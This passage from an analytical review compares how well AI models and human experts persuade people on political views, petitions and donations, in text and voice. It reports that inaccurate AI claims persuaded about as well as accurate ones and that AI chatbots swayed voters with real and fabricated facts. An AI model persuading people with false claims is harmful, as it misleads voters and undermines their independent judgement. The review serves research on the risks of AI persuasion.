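*The Sound of Persuasion*, a Brigham Young University experiment, isolates the effect of the voice more cleanly. AI agents held phone conversations with 4,300 people and tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all had the same prompt, but the researchers randomly gave each one a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Overall, the voice made no detectable difference. But female-sounding voices did worse when they took positions that clash with gender stereotypes, while male-sounding voices did not.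 OpenAI's averages could hide a similar effect.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to persuade people by voice and by text on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Both shifted opinion more than an unrelated conversation did. But only 24 people took part by voice and 32 by text. With a residual standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 8 points, so the experiment could have missed a large advantage for either. The voice group could also read a transcript on screen.

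On voice versus text, Frantzi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hilde Voorveld and colleagues. It found that agents whose prosody (the rhythm, stress and pitch of speech) matched the structure of the information seemed more human and improved people's attitude to a brand. This gives some support to the GPT-4o red teamers' worry about delivery, although an attitude to a brand is probably easier to change than a party preference.

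### Human experts who typed

In text, recent AI models have beaten human persuaders by a wide margin. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paired people with either an AI or a human for a typed conversation about one of ten UK policy questions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Across the three experiments that measured opinions, 4,055 people held 16,088 conversations.

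| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

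The AI group combined several models, including ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shifted opinion by about 13 points. That is roughly 270% of the laypeople's effect and 155% of the uncoached debaters'. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that GPT-4o's spoken conversations had 65% of the human effect. The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

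Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI was more persuasive because it wrote more. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 in under a second. In another group, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, so its replies averaged 55 words and arrived after 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

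The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with it as accurate ones. Because the restriction changed length and delay together, the experiment cannot show how much each mattered. People also enjoyed talking to the slower AI less and felt less understood, so it may not have been less persuasive only because it made fewer factual claims.

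### Whether speech imposes a similar limit

People can say more words a minute than they can type, but an AI produces text faster than it can speak. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, while the spoken conversations in the feminism experiment ran at about 126, counting both sides. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which would take a quarter of an hour to say at that pace, even if the other person never spoke. An AI that talked for half of a ten-minute conversation would say about 650 words, which is more than the restricted AI's 350 but only a third of what the unrestricted AI wrote.

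A human speaker would also have about 650 words, so the AI would lose most of its advantage in volume. The AI would probably still recall more facts. The restricted AI made 12 claims per conversation and the coached debaters made four or five, but the AI was no more persuasive, which suggests that each of the debaters' claims had more effect. If that was partly due to rapport, the debaters might be even more persuasive with a live voice.

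Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether humans would be more or less persuasive in speech. They cite recent large studies that give less reason to expect a big change. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and adding attentive, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

### Why OpenAI's human speakers came out ahead

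A limit on speed could explain why GPT-4o's voice lacked the advantage over humans that AI has in text, but not why it was less persuasive than humans. The AI with limited speed still matched the best human group and was about twice as persuasive as random laypeople.

The model and its instructions probably account for part of the difference. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, UK adults' views shifted by 8.6 points after typed conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and by 11.8 points with the March 2025 version. Across models, telling the AI to supply facts and evidence shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues used the fact-based instruction when comparing AI with human experts. OpenAI tested an early GPT-4o and does not disclose its prompt, so its AI may have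 had neither advantage.

Even the early GPT-4o's 8.6 points is close to the elite debaters' 8.3 and well above the random laypeople's 4.7, although the two studies covered different issues. If humans really were more persuasive than the AI in OpenAI's study, the human speakers were therefore probably better persuaders than ordinary people, or more effective because they could talk instead of type. Distrust of a machine is a weaker explanation, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

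The country and the type of opinion are less likely to explain the ranking, because within each study they were the same for the AI and the humans. They could still matter indirectly if facts change policy views more easily than party loyalties. An AI that relies on facts would then lose more of its persuasiveness than a human would when the subject is a party.

The nearest comparison for the size of the effect is an election experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which tested AI conversations about the 2024 US presidential race and elections in other countries. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, a typed conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.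 *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, reports an American sample of more than 2,300 people and estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

If OpenAI's unit is comparable, GPT-4o's 5.74% is therefore not low for an AI talking about American politics. The 8.85% for human conversations is the unusual figure, and is higher than the uncoached debaters achieved on policy questions.

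### Conversations and fixed messages

OpenAI found that GPT-4o was no more persuasive in conversation than with a fixed message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that text conversation increased persuasion by 41% for GPT-4o and by 52%, or 3.6 points, for the larger GPT-4.5. Earlier research was closer to OpenAI's result. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field, cites two studies in which conversation did no better than a fixed message, one of which used six-turn chats.

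Differences in the amount of content could explain much of this disagreement. The conversations in *Levers* lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for many more arguments than a 200-word text. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so ten extra claims would match GPT-4o's whole gain from conversation. If OpenAI's clips lasted as long as its conversations, they could have contained more claims, because none of the time went to the participant's replies. *Levers* therefore shows that a long exchange persuades more than a short text, but not that the back-and-forth is the reason.

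These later experiments are not entirely separate from OpenAI's work, because Luke Hewitt, a co-author of *Levers* and of the study of expert persuaders, is also listed as a contributor to the system card. The card does not identify who ran the voice study.

### After a week, a month and ten months

| Study | Time since conversation | AI effect left | Human effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's voice study | One week | 14% | 20% |
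| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | One month | 36% to 42% | Not tested |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Ten months (median) | 14% | 5% |

GPT-4o's spoken conversations lost as large a share of their effect in a week as typed AI conversations lost in ten months. The ten-month figures come from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants and 2,782 rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but participants who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

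Chance may explain part of the contrast, because OpenAI's one-week figures are very imprecise. The topic may also matter, because people hear about the parties every day in an election year, but few hear much about a particular policy in the month after discussing it. However, according to research notes on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, effects on attitudes to candidates also persisted for more than a month, so such effects can last even in an election setting.

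Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects that last for months are unlikely to come from people giving the answers they think researchers want. OpenAI's immediate measurements may have included more such answers. A fact-filled conversation may also give people more to remember than a brief or emotional appeal, but nobody can check which kind OpenAI used without its scripts and prompts.

### Opinions and actions

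OpenAI asked people which party they preferred but did not observe whether they acted on that preference. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The study ran two experiments with 14,779 people in total. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

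Approaches that changed opinions more did not reliably win more petition signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the smallest rise in signatures, 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and won signatures mainly among those who did.

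A persuader that shifts party preference less than a human does could therefore still be better at getting existing supporters to act. But correlations from so few data points are imprecise. The 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so changing minds and prompting action could still be moderately linked.

In their study of experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also compared how well AI and humans could persuade people to donate money, again in text. They gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. But a campaign that asks for money or a signature at the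 end of a conversation does not need a lasting effect, so the fading that OpenAI measured would offer little protection against it.
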